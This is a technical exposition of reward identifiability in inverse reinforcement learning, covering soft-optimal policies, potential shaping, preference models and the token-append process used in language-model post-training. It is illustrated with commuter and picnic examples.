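# Reward identifiability when the environment's dynamics are known and deterministic

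## The question and the terms it needs

A reward is identifiable if data about the behaviour or preferences it produces are enough to determine it. A reward function assigns numbers to choices or finished results, with higher numbers for better ones. Engineers usually start with a reward and compute the behaviour that earns the most of it. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from a record of behaviour.

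Suppose that when people ask a language model whether a mole on their arm looks dangerous, it recommends a doctor's visit in 80% of its answers and offers reassurance in the rest. A reward for caution would explain this behaviour, but so would a reward for length if the cautious answers happen to be longer. More data can distinguish these two rewards, because some cautious answers will be short and some reassuring ones long. But no amount of further observation can reveal whether the reward also adds ten points to every answer to this prompt, because the addition doesn't change the differences between answers and so doesn't change the behaviour. Human judgements can't reveal it either. If 80% of people prefer the cautious answer when they see both, adding ten points to each answer leaves that percentage the same.

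Identifiability concerns the second kind of ambiguity, which remains even with unlimited data. How much remains depends on the environment. Text generation is an unusual environment because we know exactly what each action does. It adds one token, a word or piece of a word, to the text.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a *state* $s$, the chooser takes an *action* $a$, and a *transition* rule produces the next state $s'$, in general only with some probability. In a deterministic process $s$ and $a$ together settle $s'$. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *reward* $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each choice. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it,

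$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later.

The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under the policy $\pi$. The *action-value function* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ after that. The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$ measures how much better $a$ does than the policy's own average in that state. With deterministic transitions,

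$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma V^{\pi}(s').$$

An action can be attractive because it brings immediate reward or because it leads to a state from which the agent can earn more reward later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard separating these two reasons as the fundamental challenge of the field.

### From a reward to data

A policy that only maximises expected return carries little information about the reward. It typically takes one action in each state with certainty, so an observer learns which action is best but not by how much. A constant reward makes every action optimal, as Cao and colleagues point out, so it fits any behaviour. People in the same observable situation also make different choices, which a strictly optimal policy cannot explain.

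The usual remedy is a bonus for randomness. The *soft-optimal policy* maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choice at that step. A choice that takes each action $a$ with probability $q_a$ has entropy $H(q)=\sum_a q_a\log(1/q_a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The *temperature* $\beta>0$ sets the weight of the bonus. At a single state the task is to pick probabilities $q_a$ that maximise $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a)+\beta H(q)$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, makes $\log q_a$ equal to $Q(s,a)/\beta$ plus a constant. Normalising then gives

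$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $Q^*$ and $V^*$ include the entropy bonuses still to come. Every action now has positive probability, and margins become visible: $\beta$ times the log ratio of two actions' probabilities is the difference between their $Q^*$ values. A high temperature flattens the choice, and as $\beta$ falls towards zero the policy approaches the strict maximiser. (Economists often write $\beta$ for the discount factor, a standing trap for anyone who reads both literatures.)

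Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, commonly swaps the entropy bonus for a penalty on departing from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training starts. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. The same derivation now yields

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

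*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) writes the same objective differently. It keeps the entropy bonus and adds $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to the reward at every token, so its $Q^*$ includes this term, unlike the $Q^*$ above.

Suppose that each of the two answers in the mole example is a single action, that the reference policy gives them equal probability, and that $\beta=1$. Frequencies of 80% and 20% then mean that the rewards differ by $\log 4$, about 1.39. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit, and so do 11.39 and 10. At $\beta=2$ the same frequencies would imply a gap of 2.77, so inferring even the size of the gap requires knowing the temperature.

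Preference data need their own link to the reward. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which a person who compares responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ prefers $y_1$ (written $y_1\succ y_2$) with probability

$$\sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward of a complete response and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of 1.39 gives 80% here too. Soft optimality and Bradley–Terry are both *choice models*, assumed rules by which a reward produces the data. Anything an analyst infers about the reward holds only as far as the assumed rule does.

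### Why the answer may be a set of rewards

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns the data that reward would produce with unlimited sampling, such as a policy or a full table of preference probabilities. Two rewards are equivalent when $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. The rewards equivalent to the true one form its *equivalence class*, and a learning method that fits the data perfectly may return any reward in that class. The true reward is *identifiable* if the class has a single member and *partially identifiable* if it has more.

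Papers use "identifiable" in different ways. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) call a reward identifiable when the data narrow it down to a specified equivalence class, which may still contain many rewards. When reading any theorem in this area, it helps to check which equivalence class it uses.

Cao and colleagues use a counting argument to show why the class seldom shrinks to one reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ free numbers. A policy has only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves $n$ numbers, one per state, that the policy does not determine, and they correspond to the value function. Potential shaping accounts for this freedom. It moves reward between a state and its successors so that the changes offset exactly, which leaves the soft-optimal policy as it was. Better estimation does not help, because Skalse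 and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits the ambiguity.

Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues represent the use as a second function $g$, which maps a reward to whatever the user wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient for that use if any two rewards with the same value of $f$ also have the same value of $g$. Every reward in the class then gives the same result as the true one, so there is no reason to narrow the class.

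*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes two very different uses of an estimated reward. Engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to recommend routes. For recommendations on the same roads, any reward that ranks the routes in the same order works. Economists had the harder task of predicting what Danish car buyers would do under different tax rates, using preferences estimated under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Rewards that imply the same behaviour now can imply different behaviour after a change. As an extreme example, Rawat and Rust set the temperature to 1 and define the reward as $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This reproduces the observed policy exactly, but it combines the true reward with the value of future states, and its predictions can fail when the transition rule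 changes.

Kalman posed the inverse question for control theory in 1964: given a control law, find all the performance indices for which it is optimal. His analysis covered linear systems with quadratic costs. Economists took up related problems in the 1970s, including Sargent's 1978 work on firms' demand for labour over time. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question into machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) then characterised every reward for which a given policy is optimal and called the surplus of solutions "degeneracy". Economists had meanwhile developed a parallel theory, dynamic discrete choice, in which Rust's 1987 paper extended McFadden's 1973 model of single choices to choices over time. Their models explain variable behaviour by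 shocks to each option's payoff that only the agent sees, whereas machine learning uses an entropy bonus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models derive the same policy from the same reward when the shocks follow the bell-shaped Gumbel distribution and the scales match. The difference is then one of interpretation, and identification results carry over between the fields.

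### Text as a decision process

In language-model training, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In this *token-append process*, the next state is always the current state with the chosen token added to the end. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the prompt "The color of the sky". Choosing "is" leads with certainty to "The color of the sky is", and then choosing "blue" leads to "The color of the sky is blue".

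Because each state contains its own history, it can be reached in only one way. Its last token is the latest action, and removing that token gives the previous state. The partial responses to a prompt therefore form a tree that branches at every token and never rejoins. (The same string of letters can sometimes be split into tokens in several ways, but the state is the sequence of tokens, so these count as different states.) An end token closes the response. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the process then stays in an absorbing state with no further reward.

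Few reinforcement-learning problems have dynamics as transparent as those of text generation, where only the reward is unknown. Sun and van der Schaar list Atari games, StarCraft and robot control among the tasks with unknown transitions, and language-model training and board games among those with known ones. Because the effect of appending a token is known, nobody has to separate the reward from beliefs about that effect. This separation is a common difficulty in economics, where behaviour reflects both what people want and what they expect their actions to bring about. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis servers that instead took the reward as known, one for winning the game and zero otherwise, and recovered the players' beliefs about where to serve.

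The discount factor, $\gamma$, is normally 1. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses this value in its account of the standard model, and Rafailov and colleagues note that training on human feedback typically doesn't use a smaller one. Sun and van der Schaar observe that with $\gamma=1$, a correct response of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct one of 300, whereas a value below 1 favours shorter responses. The general theorems of Cao and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues assume $\gamma<1$ so that sums over infinite trajectories stay finite. Text doesn't need discounting for this purpose, because a maximum length guarantees that responses end. But a theorem proved for $\gamma<1$ does not automatically apply to text, and Rafailov and colleagues separately prove the correspondence between rewards and $Q^*$ that they need.

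Rewards can be assigned to text at two levels. An *outcome reward* $R(x,y)$ is one number for the complete response $y$ to the prompt $x$. A *per-token reward* $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each choice of token, and its sum over the response is the corresponding outcome reward. Han and Hu turn an outcome reward into a per-token one by assigning all of it to the end token and zero to every other token. This placement is a convention, because other placements have the same total and a soft-optimal policy does not determine which is the true one.

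### What "the objective" can mean

People use "the objective" of a post-trained model to mean at least three things. The *intended objective* is what the developers want, such as medical answers that are accurate and suitably cautious, and nobody has a formula for it.

The *encoded objective* is what the training signal scores. It may come from labellers' choices between answers, or from a grader, which is a program or another model that marks responses. If hurried labellers tend to prefer longer answers, length becomes part of the encoded objective even though no developer asked for it. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a rule can check the final answer, but Sun and van der Schaar stress that even there someone has to construct the reward from data.

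The *behavioural objective* is any reward for which the trained model's behaviour is soft-optimal. At least one such reward always exists, because Rafailov and colleagues show that the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens are the optimal $Q$-function for some reward in the token-append process. This holds for any language model, including one with random weights, so a reward that fits a model's behaviour is weak evidence that training instilled that reward, or that the model pursues anything.

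An identifiability theorem relates a record to the reward that produced it, given a choice model. The theorem applies to the encoded objective if the record consists of labels, and to the behavioural objective if it consists of a model's outputs or probabilities. Inferring the intended objective from either one requires a further assumption, such as that the labellers judged as the developers would have wished, and no amount of the same data can establish that assumption.

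## Find which rewards each kind of data leaves possible

Finding the rewards that fit a record takes four steps: naming the data source (such as a log of actions, a list of scores or people's choices between outcomes), naming the choice model, deriving the equivalence class, and comparing that class with the intended use. The results in this section hold for any known dynamics, random or deterministic, and assume unlimited data and a correct choice model.

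For example, each morning a commuter takes either the train to a station or the bus to a stop, and then walks to the office. The reward consists of four unknown numbers, one for each ride and one for each walk.

### Behaviour that is always optimal

Suppose the commuter takes the train every day, and an analyst assumes that this is optimal. A reward of 1 for the train ride would explain the choice, as would a reward of 1 for the walk from the station or a penalty of 100 for the bus, with 0 for everything else in each case. A reward of 0 for everything would also explain it, because every route would then be optimal.

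Any other constant reward also works here, but only because both routes have two steps. If the bus journey had three, a reward of 1 per step would favour the bus. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, notes that adding a constant is harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

In 2000 Ng and Russell gave the exact condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let the policy $\pi$ take one action in each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and $P_a$ the matrix for taking action $a$ everywhere. The values of the states are then $V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r$, and $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

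$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r\;\ge\;0$$

in every state. In words, the action that $\pi$ takes must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If $r$ is constant then so is $V$, and the left side is zero whatever the policy. The conditions are linear inequalities, so doubling a solution gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together.

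When the reward also depends on the action, the condition becomes that no action has a positive advantage. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with the set of all rewards that meet this condition, which they call the feasible reward set. Earlier methods picked one member of the set by some rule, such as the widest margin between the expert's actions and the rest. Metelli and colleagues instead estimate the whole set and postpone the choice. For episodes of $H$ steps, every feasible reward has the form

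$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a\big]-c_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_h(a\mid s)=0\},\qquad c_h\ge 0,$$

where $h$ numbers the steps and $V_{H+1}=0$. To build one, choose any values $V$ for the states. The first two terms then give a reward under which all actions are equally good. Next, subtract any penalty $c$, which may be zero, from the actions that the expert never takes. The formula depends on whether the expert ever takes an action, but not on how often. A strict optimiser takes two actions in the same state only if they are tied, so a commuter who takes the train on 80% of days gives the analyst the same information as one who tosses a coin.

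The zero reward belongs to every feasible set because the penalties may all be zero. Skalse and colleagues exclude it in most cases by assuming that the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. An action that never appears must then be worse than those that do, so its penalty must be strictly positive. They concede that this assumption may be demanding, but argue that making it wrongly does little harm if the goal is to compute a good policy, because the learned reward still won't make a bad action optimal.

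Metelli and colleagues also ask how much the feasible set changes when the analyst has only estimates of the dynamics. If the reward may be any bounded function of step, state and action, small errors change the set only slightly. If the analyst restricts the reward further, small errors can change the set much more. Suppose the expert picks an action that leads to state $s_+$ slightly more than half the time and otherwise to $s_-$, while the alternative leads to each exactly half the time. If only states carry reward, the choice implies that $s_+$ is at least as good as $s_-$. An analyst who estimates that the chosen action leads to $s_+$ slightly less than half the time will conclude that $s_-$ is at least as good as $s_+$.

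Knowing the dynamics exactly removes this danger and the need for queries to learn them. Metelli and colleagues prove that when the dynamics are unknown, estimating the set of possible rewards to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ takes on the order of $\frac{H^3nk}{\varepsilon^2}\big(\log\frac1\delta+n\big)$ queries for $n$ states and $k$ actions. Sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

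### Potential shaping

The freedom to choose $V$ in that formula was already familiar to engineers from a different problem. They often add small rewards along the way to speed up learning, for example for getting closer to a goal, and these hints sometimes change what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures to hints of the wrong form and showed which form is safe. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state, and set

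$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The theorem says that $r'$ and $r$ have the same optimal policies, whatever the dynamics. To prove it, add up the new rewards along $n$ steps of a trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, and the two cancel. The last potential also disappears, because the factor $\gamma^n$ shrinks it to zero in an endless process with $\gamma<1$, and the definition requires $\Phi=0$ at terminal states in a process that ends. So the return of every trajectory that starts in $s_0$ falls by $\Phi(s_0)$, as does the expected return of every policy, and the best policy remains the best. The same argument works from any state, so $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and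 $V^\pi(s)$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$, and their difference, the advantage, does not change.

Shaping also leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged. The entropy bonus depends on the policy, not the reward, so shaping lowers every policy's soft objective by the same $\Phi(s_0)$. Without discounting, the shaping terms around a closed loop sum to zero, so an agent can't gain shaping reward by repeating the loop.

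Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies. This result concerns changes that are safe in every environment. Someone who infers a reward from behaviour usually has one particular environment, in which more changes can be safe. For example, if the commuter always takes the train, lowering the reward for the bus from 0 to −100 does not change the optimal policy. Shaping cannot produce this change, because it preserves the gap between the two routes and this change widens it. Similarly, if an action leads to a random outcome, one can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another while keeping the average fixed. Cao and colleagues note more generally that with fixed dynamics, shaping potentials do not describe all the rewards that lead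 to a given policy.

### Soft-optimal behaviour

A soft-optimal commuter who takes the train on 80% of days provides more information, because the percentage now depends on how much better the train route is. Cao and colleagues describe exactly what remains open. Their Theorem 1 takes a policy that gives every action positive probability, a discount factor $\gamma<1$ and *any* function $v$ of the state. There is then exactly one reward for which the policy is soft-optimal and $v$ is its value function:

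$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$.

One half of the proof solves the soft-optimality equations for the reward. A soft-optimal policy satisfies $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Rearranging gives the formula with $V^*$ in place of $v$, so the policy and the values together determine the reward.

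The other half shows that every $v$ is possible. Take the reward in the formula and add the discounted expected $v$ of the next state, which leaves $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Putting this into the equation for the soft value gives

$$\beta\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)}{\beta}\Big)=v(s)+\beta\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ solves the equation, and for $\gamma<1$ the equation has only one solution.

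In the commuter example, $\beta=1$. The trip always ends at the office, so no discounting is needed and $\gamma=1$. Each choice of values for the three places gives a different reward, and under each of the rewards below, the commuter takes the train 80% of the time.

| $v$(home) | $v$(station) | $v$(stop) | Train ride | Bus ride | Walk from station | Walk from stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
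| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.61 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.61 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 1.61 | 5 | 0 | −3.61 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. The second row describes someone who likes the train ride, the third someone who is indifferent between the rides and likes the walk from the station, and the last someone who hates the train but puts up with it for the sake of the walk. However many mornings the analyst observes, they can't tell from the commuter's choices which of these people the commuter is. In all four rows, though, the train route earns 1.39 more in total than the bus route. This depends on each ride always ending at the same place.

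The free values, one for each state, are the $n$ numbers missing from the earlier count. The example has four rewards and the policy supplies one number, the 80%, so three remain free, namely the values of home, station and stop. Subtracting one compatible reward from another cancels the policy term and leaves $w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')\mid s,a]$ for some function $w$. This is potential shaping with $\Phi=-w$, averaged over the next state. The extra freedom of the strictly optimal case is gone, because a heavier penalty on the bus would now make bus rides less frequent.

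Economists proved this result first, for dynamic discrete choice. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that two per-period utilities differ only by a state-dependent potential if they give the same choice probabilities under the same dynamics and discount factor. Cao and colleagues gave the explicit version for entropy-regularised decision processes nearly two decades later.

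Cao and colleagues worked with finitely many states and actions, and others have since relaxed this. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe the same class for general state spaces. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous actions as well, where one more ambiguity appears. The reward can also change on any set of events that has probability zero under the policy, such as one exact steering angle. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) restates the theorem for finite episodes in which the policy and the reward may both vary from step to step. Each choice of values for every step, ending at zero, again gives exactly one reward. (Requiring the same reward at every step can shrink the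 class, as Cao and colleagues show for finite episodes.)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a state-only potential shifts the scores of all actions in a state equally, so the likelihood of the data is flat along a subspace of rewards. A program that maximises the likelihood will still return one of these rewards, but which one depends on its starting point or on any extra condition its designers imposed, not on the data.

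### Scores and comparisons

Other kinds of data reveal different things about the reward. For each kind, Skalse and colleagues catalogued the changes to the reward that leave the data the same. Their catalogue includes potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and a few other types of change.

*Redistribution over successor states* is possible when the reward may depend on where an action leads. If a picnic has an even chance of sun or rain, rewards of 10 for sun and 0 for rain have the same average as 5 for each. Someone who only sees whether people go on picnics can't tell these two sets of rewards apart. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action.

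A *mask* changes the reward arbitrarily on transitions that the data can't include. A transition is *impossible* if its action never leads from its first state to its second. It is *unreachable* if it could happen from its first state, but no trajectory from a permitted starting state contains it.

For a strict optimiser, an *optimality-preserving* change is one that keeps the same set of best actions in every state. Such changes include shaping, rescaling, redistribution, and heavier penalties on actions that are already worse than the best.

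The comparisons in the catalogue are between *complete trajectories*, which begin in a starting state and run to the end, or between *fragments*, which can begin anywhere and have any length. The person follows the Bradley–Terry rule with a known temperature in noisy comparisons, and always picks the option with the higher return in noiseless ones. A *lottery* is a gamble over trajectories with stated probabilities.

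| Data, with unlimited sampling | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | All optimality-preserving changes |
| Soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping; redistribution over successor states |
| Trajectories sampled from a soft-optimal policy | The same, plus a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Numerical returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with potential zero at every starting state; a mask of unreachable transitions |
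| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least those for noisy comparisons, plus positive rescaling; the full list is unknown |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | A mask of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | A mask of impossible transitions; positive rescaling; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
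| Preferences over lotteries of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; positive rescaling; a mask of unreachable transitions |

The telescoping sum explains the entries for complete trajectories. Shaping lowers each return by the potential of the starting state, so exact returns would reveal any nonzero potential there. Comparisons reveal only differences between returns, so a potential that is the same at every starting state does not affect them.

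The catalogue assumes that people also compare trajectories with different starts. If they only compare trajectories from the same start, the potential can take a different value at each start. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, call two rewards *weakly trajectory equivalent* if their returns differ by a constant that may depend on the starting state, and *strongly trajectory equivalent* if the constant is the same for all starts. The strictest relation, *state-action equivalence*, requires the rewards themselves to differ by the same constant everywhere. In their setting, where all episodes have the same length, state-action equivalence implies strong trajectory equivalence, which implies weak trajectory equivalence, which implies that the soft-optimal policies agree. Whether the converse of any of these implications holds depends on the environment.

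Noisy comparisons of fragments stand out in the table because they determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If people prefer the step with probability $p$, its reward is $\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is hard to say what one would ask a real labeller to get this number. If labellers only compared single steps with each other, the reward would be determined only up to an additive constant.

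Noisy answers give more information about the reward than perfect ones, because how often a person errs depends on the size of the gap between returns. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 10. A person who never errs ranks them in that order, and would give the same ranking if the returns were 0, 9 and 10. A person who errs by the Bradley–Terry rule at temperature 1 prefers the middle trajectory to the worst one 73% of the time in the first case and more than 99.9% of the time in the second.

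The difference matters when an action has uncertain results. Suppose the options are the middle trajectory for certain or a coin toss between the best and the worst. The coin toss averages 5 in both cases, so it is the better choice in the first, where the middle trajectory is worth 1, and the worse choice in the second, where that trajectory is worth 9. Preferences over lotteries reveal relative sizes even when choices contain no noise, because people compare such gambles directly.

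Skalse and colleagues caution that noisy data has this advantage only if the analyst sees the same pair judged many times and the errors follow the assumed formula. Many other kinds of error carry no information about size. The noisy rows of the table also assume a known temperature. If it is unknown, those rows should also include positive rescaling.

For policies, the analogous question is which kind of softmax the chooser follows. Skalse and colleagues also consider a *Boltzmann-rational* chooser, who randomises now but evaluates each action as if every later choice will be optimal. A soft-optimal chooser takes the later randomness into account. Under both models, the reward can be identified only up to the same set of transformations. An analyst who assumes the wrong model will still generally infer the wrong class of rewards, because applying those transformations to a different reward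 can give a different class.

Trajectories from a strict optimiser are among the least informative data in the catalogue. They never enter some parts of the environment, and the reward there can take any values that would not have made a detour into those parts worthwhile.

### Compare the class with the use

Skalse and colleagues place data sources and uses in a single ordering. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data from the first also produce the same data from the second. The sufficiency test described earlier applies this relation to a source and a use. For example, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories are enough to determine the trajectories that a soft-optimal agent would produce, because every reward change listed in their row of the table also leaves those trajectories the same.

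In some pairs of data sources, each source reveals differences between rewards that the other misses. $Q$-values would reveal shaping but not redistribution over successor states, while returns would reveal redistribution but not every kind of shaping. Combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

The most common use of a learned reward is to compute an optimal policy in the environment that supplied the data. Returns, noisy comparisons, and trajectories from optimal or soft-optimal agents are all sufficient for this. Noiseless comparisons are not, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how to choose between gambles.

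Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in expected return between any two policies is the same for every reward compatible with a soft-optimal policy. Switching between compatible rewards changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. An analyst can therefore compare policies using $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as the reward, without knowing the true reward. They can also use this reward to predict what the agent would do if someone removed an option, such as a treatment. Both uses require the dynamics and the discount factor to stay the same.

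All four versions of the commuter fit the old behaviour perfectly, but they don't all predict the same behaviour when the dynamics change. Suppose the bus company reroutes the bus to end at the station, so that anyone who takes it also gets whatever reward the walk from there has. The first two rows of the table predict that the commuter will still take the train on 80% of days. The third predicts 50%, since both routes now include the pleasant walk and the commuter doesn't mind which ride he takes to get there. The last predicts about 3%.

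If the reward can depend on the successor state, the prediction can be worse still. If sun and rain are equally likely, rewards of 1,005 for sun and −995 for rain average 5, as do rewards of 10 for sun and 0 for rain. If the chance of sun rises to 60%, the averages become 205 and 6. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, and for any average one chooses, some reward fits the old data perfectly and has that average under the new probabilities. This applies to every data source one can compute from a $Q$-function, including all the policies in the catalogue.

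Shaping classes can help engineers plan when the reward is uncertain. A robust planner looks for a policy that does well under the worst reward in some set. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds that set from one representative of each shaping class, so that the planner doesn't treat versions of the same objective as different objectives. The grouping assumes that the dynamics stay fixed. The commuter's four rewards would count as one objective before the rerouting and at least three afterwards. Observing what the commuter did next would rule some of them out, and Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a constant.

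## Work out what deterministic dynamics change

Known dynamics and deterministic dynamics help in different ways. An analyst who watches an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to estimate both the policy, from how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the transition rule, from what follows each action. Cao and colleagues note that simple frequency counts converge to both if every state-action pair keeps recurring. If the analyst already knows the dynamics, only the policy remains to be estimated, and unlimited data let the analyst determine it. Any remaining ambiguity is about the reward.

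Determinism then removes some of the ambiguity about the reward.

### One successor for each action

Redistribution over successor states changes rewards while keeping an action's average reward fixed, which requires at least two possible successors. If an action can lead to only one state, its average reward is the reward for arriving there, so that reward can't change. Redistribution can still change the rewards of impossible transitions, but this doesn't affect any trajectory's return.

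For a soft-optimal policy, that leaves potential shaping as the only ambiguity in the reward for possible transitions. Determinism does not restrict shaping. The shaping term depends on the next state, which the current state and action determine. Skalse and colleagues point out that every shaped version of a reward $r(s,a)$ is therefore still a function of $s$ and $a$.

The rewards of impossible transitions start to matter if the dynamics change. This is why a reward can fit the old data perfectly and still have any average under new transition probabilities, which is the negative result on transfer. The proof writes the old and new probabilities for one state and action as two vectors. Two different probability vectors are never multiples of each other, so one can always choose rewards for the successors that give the correct average under the old probabilities and any chosen average under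 the new ones. In a deterministic process the result follows directly, because if an action used to lead to $s'$ and now leads to $s''$, the old data don't limit the reward for the transition to $s''$.

Where the old and new dynamics agree, the two vectors are equal and the theorem doesn't apply. So it gives no reason to distrust a learned reward in a process whose transition rule never changes, such as appending a token. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend on the successor state. Even when they don't, shaping can make transfer fail, which is why the commuter's four rewards differed on the rerouted bus.

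### Why probability follows return

Suppose that an episode starts in $s_0$ and lasts for $T$ decisions, with no discounting. The value of a state now depends on how many decisions are left, so write it as $V_t(s)$, with $V_T=0$. At each step the soft-optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-V_t(s_t).$$

Because the transitions are certain, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions. In the sum of their logarithms the intermediate values cancel, as potentials do under shaping, and only the first value survives:

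$$P(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{G(\tau)-V_0(s_0)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The probability of a trajectory is therefore proportional to the exponential of its return divided by the temperature. The same telescoping proof appears in *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) and in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If the agent is instead penalized for departing from a reference policy, the right-hand side is also multiplied by the probability of $\tau$ under that policy.

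Determinism removes the transition probabilities from the product and makes the value term in each equation the value of the actual next state. With random transitions, that term would be an average over the possible next states and wouldn't cancel.

For the commuter, returns of 1.39 for the train and 0 for the bus have exponentials of 4 and 1, which gives the train its 80% probability. The formula assigns probability to whole routes, not first actions. If there were two walks from the bus stop to the office, and the bus route's return were 0 with either one, the three routes would have weights of 4, 1 and 1, and the train's probability would fall to two thirds.

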